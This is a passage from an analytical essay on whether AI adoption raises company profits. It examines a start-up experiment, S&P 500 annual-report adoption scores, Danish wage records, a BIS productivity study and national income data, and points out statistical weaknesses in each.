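Compared with the control group, the start-ups that saw these examples found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff.

This is much better evidence than McKinsey's comparison of high performers with everyone else. Random assignment determined who saw the examples, so better management can't explain the difference. The lessons also came before the revenue.

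The 1.9 figure is less reliable than it looks, however, because the gains in revenue were largest among the top tenth of firms. For example, if nine-tenths of firms in both groups earned an average of $2,000, and the top tenth of the control group earned $10,000 each, the control group's overall average would be $2,800. For the trained group to average 1.9 times that, its top tenth would have to earn about $35,000 each. With around 255 firms in each group, some 25 firms would then account for the entire difference. One start-up in the programme went from nothing to $40,000 in ten weeks, so a few lucky contracts could change the result considerably.

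In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides reports that a chart in the full paper shows 46.6% of the trained firms had any revenue, compared with 48.1% of the control group. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers, unless the two measures define payment differently. The figures also suggest that the training helped some firms earn much more but didn't increase the share of firms earning anything.

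In their registered plan for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) listed three primary outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months later. Revenue and costs were among the secondary outcomes. Researchers who measure many things are more likely to find a large effect by luck, so a secondary result should be tested in a second experiment before anyone relies on it.

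The experiment's headline results are about revenue, and a start-up can double its revenue while losing more money than before. The results are therefore not enough to support Nielsen's claim, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, that the experiment proves "profitable AI is workflow redesign". The figures also come largely from founders' weekly reports, though it is easier for founders to know their own sales than what sales would have been without AI.

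The firms were also small, with a median team of four people. A team that size can reorganise much faster than a mid-sized company with 500 employees and old software. *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the results are not a forecast for established businesses.

An earlier experiment with small businesses did measure profit, and its results were less encouraging. Cruces and colleagues report that researchers gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI business adviser and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. The adviser helped owners who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. The start-ups may have done better because people showed them where to use AI, because they had better models, or simply because they were ambitious young technology firms.

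### What the experiments leave out

Most experiments follow one task or one kind of work, so they miss what happens later in the process. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 companies as they adopted AI for coding. The study covered the whole path from writing code to finished software, though it wasn't a randomised experiment. Programmers produced more code, but part of the gain didn't reach finished software because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back.

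The experiments were also short. The office task took about 20 minutes and the start-up programme lasted ten weeks. A longer trial could find smaller effects if shoppers tire of the chatbot, or larger ones if staff get better at using AI. Its results would also have to include the early costs of training and reorganisation.

The experiments hardly account for rivals. The retailer tested its chatbot while its competitors carried on as usual, so some of its extra sales may have come at other shops' expense. Suppose that 1.5 of the middling firm's 2.5 in extra revenue comes from customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. Once every shop has a similar chatbot, those customers spread out again. The firm keeps 1.0 in revenue and 0.4 in EBIT, less than half the gain that a perfectly run experiment would have measured. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that competition could offset the gains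 in this way.

An experiment on the profits of whole companies would answer McKinsey's question properly, but it would have to be very large. Suppose AI adds 0.4 to the typical firm's EBIT of 10, and EBIT at similar firms has a standard deviation of 3. By a common rule of thumb, the experiment would need about 16 × (3 / 0.4)² = 900 firms with AI and another 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Adjusting for each firm's past profits would reduce that number, but hundreds of companies would still have to go without AI for a year or more. METR had difficulty finding programmers who would go without it for a few hours at a time.

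## What company accounts and official statistics show

Researchers who can't run an experiment on whole companies can use annual reports, a supplier's usage logs or a survey to find out which firms or workers use AI, then match this to existing accounts or payroll data. Unlike McKinsey's survey, accounts and payroll data don't depend on anyone's opinion of how much AI has helped.

The main problem is that better firms tend to adopt AI earlier. In this invented example, AI makes no difference to profit at all:

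| | Profit margin in 2022 | Profit margin in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI in 2023 | 14% | 15% | +1 point |
| Firms that didn't | 10% | 11% | +1 point |

Adopters' margins were 4 points higher than other companies' in 2025, but the gap was the same before they had AI. A researcher who looked only at 2025 might credit AI for it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the old gap from the new one and gives the right answer, zero. This method removes any advantage that adopters have always had, but not one that was already growing before they adopted AI.

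### Bigger and richer firms went first

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked accounts of US listed companies to records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of the chatbot for large organisations. The median adopter had 2024 revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median of other listed companies.

Firms with higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise the following year, even compared with firms of similar size in the same industry. Firms that had spent more on research, management and sales were also more likely to adopt it. A simple comparison would therefore have shown higher revenue per employee at adopting firms even before they started using the product.

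Use varied widely after adoption. Total output from ChatGPT Enterprise, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at their firm, while executives sent fewer than average. McKinsey's respondents were mostly senior, so they may be judging AI after using it less than their junior staff do.

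Chatterji and colleagues warn against equating rapid adoption with "immediate productivity transformation". A firm that has bought access still has to find good uses for AI, spread them among its staff and fit them into its work. Their data also don't measure what each message achieved, so someone who needs ten attempts to get a usable paragraph counts as a heavier user than someone who needs one. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, which also paid the other two as contractors. This makes their caution more believable, since OpenAI would presumably prefer a paper showing that its product raises profits.

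### Measuring adoption from annual reports

Usage logs from one supplier miss firms that use a competitor's AI. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used annual reports instead. Large American companies must file these with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law forbids materially misleading statements in them. The researchers extracted every paragraph about AI from reports for 2016 to 2025 and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5:

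| Score | Meaning | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of use | Everest mentions AI only in connection with new regulation |
| 2 | Exploring | Best Buy trains staff in AI so that they can help customers |
| 3 | Pilot, or use in specific products and processes | Fiserv uses AI in customer service and fraud prevention |
| 4 | In production, with expected financial results | FedEx uses AI to run its operations more efficiently |
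| 5 | Deeply integrated | Meta uses AI to rank content, target advertising and develop products |

In 2025, 11.4% of the companies scored 5, up from 3.1% in 2022. About two-thirds of these were technology companies. Outside technology and finance, the share rose from 1% to 5.7%.

These scores are a stricter test than McKinsey's. About a fifth of S&P 500 companies scored 4 or 5, whereas 54% of McKinsey's respondents at large organisations said AI was scaling across the enterprise. A company whose staff all write their emails with a chatbot could score 1 if its annual report didn't mention the chatbot. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the 80% who feel more productive.

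The scores are also noisy. Tyson Foods dropped from 4 to 1 between 2023 and 2024, and the share of financial companies scoring 5 fell from 9.4% to 3.8% in a year, although probably few of them had stopped using AI. Netflix scored 1 every year, despite its well-known use of machine learning to recommend films. Industry averages match two other measures of adoption well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.87, but that doesn't show that the scores rank companies correctly within an industry.

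### Higher margins, but no more revenue per employee

Yu and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years, after allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. The table gives their results for companies outside technology, relative to having no AI:

| Use of AI | Net profit margin | Revenue per employee | Number of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −1.7 points | −4% | −6% |
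| Pilot | −2.7 points | −4% | −2% |
| In production | +2.4 points | −1% | −6% |
| Deeply integrated | +12.6 points | 0% | +22% |

Net profit is what remains after interest and tax, so this isn't quite the EBIT margin, but the two usually move together. Yu and colleagues interpret the first column as a J-curve: companies pay for AI early and profit from it later. Technology companies had no such dip, and their margins were about 5 points higher with deep integration.

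A gain of 12.6 points is too large to be a believable effect of AI. It would raise a typical firm's EBIT margin from 10% to 22.6%, and AI would account for more than half of the firm's EBIT. The estimate also depends on only 19 companies. They employed 22% more people with the same revenue per employee, so their sales had also grown by about 22%. Fast-growing companies can afford ambitious AI projects, and growth often raises margins by itself. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their results as correlations.

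The scoring adds to the problem. To score 5, a company has to describe AI as central to its strategy and financial performance, which a company with disappointing AI projects is unlikely to do. McKinsey's definition of a high performer has a similar flaw.

The dip is also doubtful. When Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the pilot group's shortfall shrank from 2.7 points to 1.7, which could easily be chance. One company in the pilot group had a margin of −854% in one year, which alone lowers the group's average by about 0.9 points. The unadjusted difference in average margin between the pilot group and companies without AI was only 1.9 points. The median margin was higher in the pilot group, at 12% compared with 11%.

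Yu and colleagues report no significant association between AI and productivity, measured by revenue per employee. That holds for deep integration, but the 4% shortfalls among companies exploring or piloting AI are too large to be explained by chance. Companies running pilots also had 2% fewer employees, so their total revenue was more than 6% lower. A pilot project is unlikely to reduce a large company's sales by 6%. More likely, companies with weak sales try AI in the hope of cutting costs. Selection may therefore work in both directions, with thriving companies adopting AI deeply and struggling ones experimenting with it.

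The early losses and later gains at American manufacturers, mentioned above, are more direct evidence of a J-curve. Yu and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for the same pattern in productivity. But rebuilding a factory's production planning around AI is much more disruptive than buying chatbot subscriptions for an office. The manufacturing results make a dip plausible elsewhere, but they don't show how deep or long it would be.

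### What share prices add

If AI's profits are still to come, share prices might already reflect them. Yu and colleagues tested this with Tobin's q, here a company's market value divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. Technology companies that used AI had a Tobin's q roughly 13% to 15% higher than those that didn't. But the difference mostly disappeared when Yu and colleagues compared companies in the same sector and year, which suggests that investors had raised the value of the whole sector rather than of its heaviest AI users in particular.

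Outside technology, deep AI integration was associated with a Tobin's q more than a fifth lower. Two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, accounted for much of that gap. Their market values had fallen because of weak demand and slowing growth while they were adopting more AI.

Share prices are a poor guide to profits from AI. Yu and colleagues mention Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would become "NewBird AI".

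### Danish pay records

Wage records can show whether workers received the gains that are missing from profits. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development, marketing and accounting. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, linked the workers' answers to monthly records of their pay and hours.

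Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI use earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement. But they already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After that, the pay of users and non-users changed by about the same amount, and the results rule out an average effect of more than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who said they saved over an hour a day.

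Selection is probably a smaller problem here than in the S&P 500 study. Humlum and Vestergaard followed the same people from years before chatbots existed and checked that users' pay wasn't already rising much faster than non-users'. Within an occupation, firm characteristics such as size, age and productivity also explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether employers encouraged chatbots.

Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no unusual change in employment or total wage bills, even where they also provided training and their own chatbot. The number of young people working in these occupations fell, as it did in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. So these employers don't seem to have turned saved time into lower wage costs, even by hiring fewer beginners. Their profits could still have risen through higher sales or lower spending on suppliers,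 but Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check this because their data on company finances ended in 2022.

The Danish answers don't fit very well with the Korean explanation that workers take the saved time as leisure at work. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. People may be reluctant to tell a government statistics office that they took more breaks. But if most of the answers are honest, the saved time went into work that had not changed pay or staffing by the end of 2024.

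Company accounts and official statistics show far smaller gains than experiments do. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports productivity gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, with generally smaller gains in studies of ordinary workplaces. Part of the drop is expected because trials cover tasks that suit AI, which are only part of the job a worker is paid for.

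### A 4% gain in Europe

The most positive result comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper covering more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It estimates that AI raised labour productivity at European adopters by 4%, without reducing employment in the short run. Medium-sized and large firms gained most.

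The researchers used an instrumental variable to deal with selection. Such a variable affects whether a firm adopts AI but shouldn't affect its productivity in any other way. They matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's adoption. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* lists sector, size and investment intensity among the matching characteristics.

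For example, suppose two Italian firms have American counterparts that are equally likely to use AI, but only one of the two adopts it, because it has a brilliant manager. The method compares both firms with firms whose American counterparts rarely use AI, rather than with each other. A manager in Italy doesn't affect how many American firms adopt AI, so good management at individual firms shouldn't distort the result.

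This method can overstate AI's effect because similar firms in two places often face similar market conditions. If American firms of a certain kind adopt AI because demand for their products is booming, demand may also be booming for their European counterparts. The estimate would then include some of the effect of the boom. The 4% is better evidence than a simple comparison of adopters with other firms, but it isn't as good as a randomised trial.

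A 4% gain in productivity also doesn't mean a 4% gain in profit. The working paper attributes the higher productivity to capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment, software or other capital, which firms have to pay for. Workers at the adopting firms also earned more, although the Danish results show that such a premium can predate AI.

The typical firm's staff costs and EBIT add up to 40. If AI raises that total by 4%, the firm has another 1.6. If it spends 0.9 of this on higher pay and 0.6 a year on new software and equipment, EBIT rises by only 0.1. A finance director could easily miss such a small increase, even though the productivity gain is real.

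### Why national productivity doesn't settle it

If AI were transforming company finances across the United States, the effect might show up in national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

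The 2.1% figure doesn't isolate AI's contribution. Productivity was growing before chatbots existed, and its growth also depends on demand, investment and the mix of industries. Growth might have been even slower without AI.

Even a useful contribution from AI would be hard to see in productivity statistics. American workers reported in late 2024 that AI saved 1.4% of all working hours. If that share had risen by one percentage point over the latest year, and employers had turned half of the extra time into output, AI would have added about 0.5 points to productivity growth. Growth without AI would then have been 1.6%, which wouldn't have looked unusual. *AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) simulates a gain of about 1% over five years, or 0.2 points a year, which ordinary fluctuations would hide.

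Comparing industries helps a little, because those that adopted less AI serve as a comparison group. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found no clear evidence that employment changed differently in European and US industries that adopted more AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *From AI investment to GDP growth*, consider it too early to judge definitively how generative AI will affect productivity in the long run.

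### Whose profits are rising?

The division of national income looks more dramatic. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is everything earned from production in the country, including pay, profits, rent and interest. If employees' share stays that low, 2026 will be the first year it has been below half since records began in 1929.

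Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that labour's share of income has been declining across advanced economies since the 1980s, long before chatbots. The latest fall could have several causes, and the overall figure doesn't show how much of it, if any, comes from companies keeping the gains from AI.

It also mixes companies that use AI with companies that sell it. Suppose a chipmaker spends 10 on making AI chips and sells them to a data-centre company for 30. The chipmaker reports a profit of 20 immediately. The buyer spreads its cost over five years, so its profit falls by only 6 in the first year. Their combined profit has risen by 14 before anyone has used the chips for useful work. Employees' share of national income falls too, because most of the new income is profit.

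Google, Amazon and Meta together expected to invest roughly $500 billion in 2026, much of it in AI, according to figures collected by Yu and colleagues. That spending is revenue for chipmakers and builders, but it does not show whether an insurer or a furniture manufacturer has made money from AI.

McKinsey's 37% mostly concerns companies that use AI, and a supplier's profit can come at their expense. In the earlier examples, the middling firm lost money on AI while its supplier gained 0.2 in revenue. A stock-market index containing both companies could still rise.

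The S&P 500 results for technology companies have the same problem. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both scored 5 every year from 2016 to 2025. The higher margins of deep adopters in that sector may come partly from selling AI. The results for other sectors are more relevant to McKinsey's question, but they depend on those 19 companies.

### How much the records could miss

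The accounts and wage records mostly fit McKinsey's finding that a majority of respondents can't attribute any profit to AI. Revenue per employee didn't rise at the S&P 500 companies that used AI most deeply, and wage bills didn't fall at Danish workplaces that encouraged its use. The European result fits less well. Its 4% gain at adopters is nearly ten times what the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported, assuming their average of 0.29% came entirely from the 69% of firms using AI.

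None of these records can show that the 37% are wrong, though, because the contributions they report are mostly too small to detect. Most are probably below 5% of EBIT, as in 2025, or less than 0.53 at the middling firm. The table shows how large a change each set of records could miss, using the margins of error for the S&P 500 studies and the 2% limit for Denmark:

| Records | Change that could go unnoticed | Equivalent at the middling firm |
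|---|---|---|
| Profit margins, S&P 500 companies outside technology with AI in production | 5.5 points | EBIT rises by 5.5 |
| Revenue per employee, S&P 500 companies outside technology with deep integration | 7% | 33 fewer jobs, saving 2.0 |
| Pay of Danish chatbot users | 2% | Pay rises by 0.3, if half the staff use AI |

The first of these is ten times McKinsey's threshold for a high performer. Yu and colleagues would need roughly 200 times as much data to detect a contribution of 0.53 points reliably, which is more than the S&P 500 can supply. The Danish records are much more precise, but even a 2% pay rise for the middling firm's AI users would offset half of the 0.6 that they save.

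National profit figures would be no better at showing AI's effect. If 37% of companies had each raised their profits by 3% with AI, and all companies were the same size, total profits would be 1.1% higher. An ordinary change in demand or energy prices could easily hide that increase.
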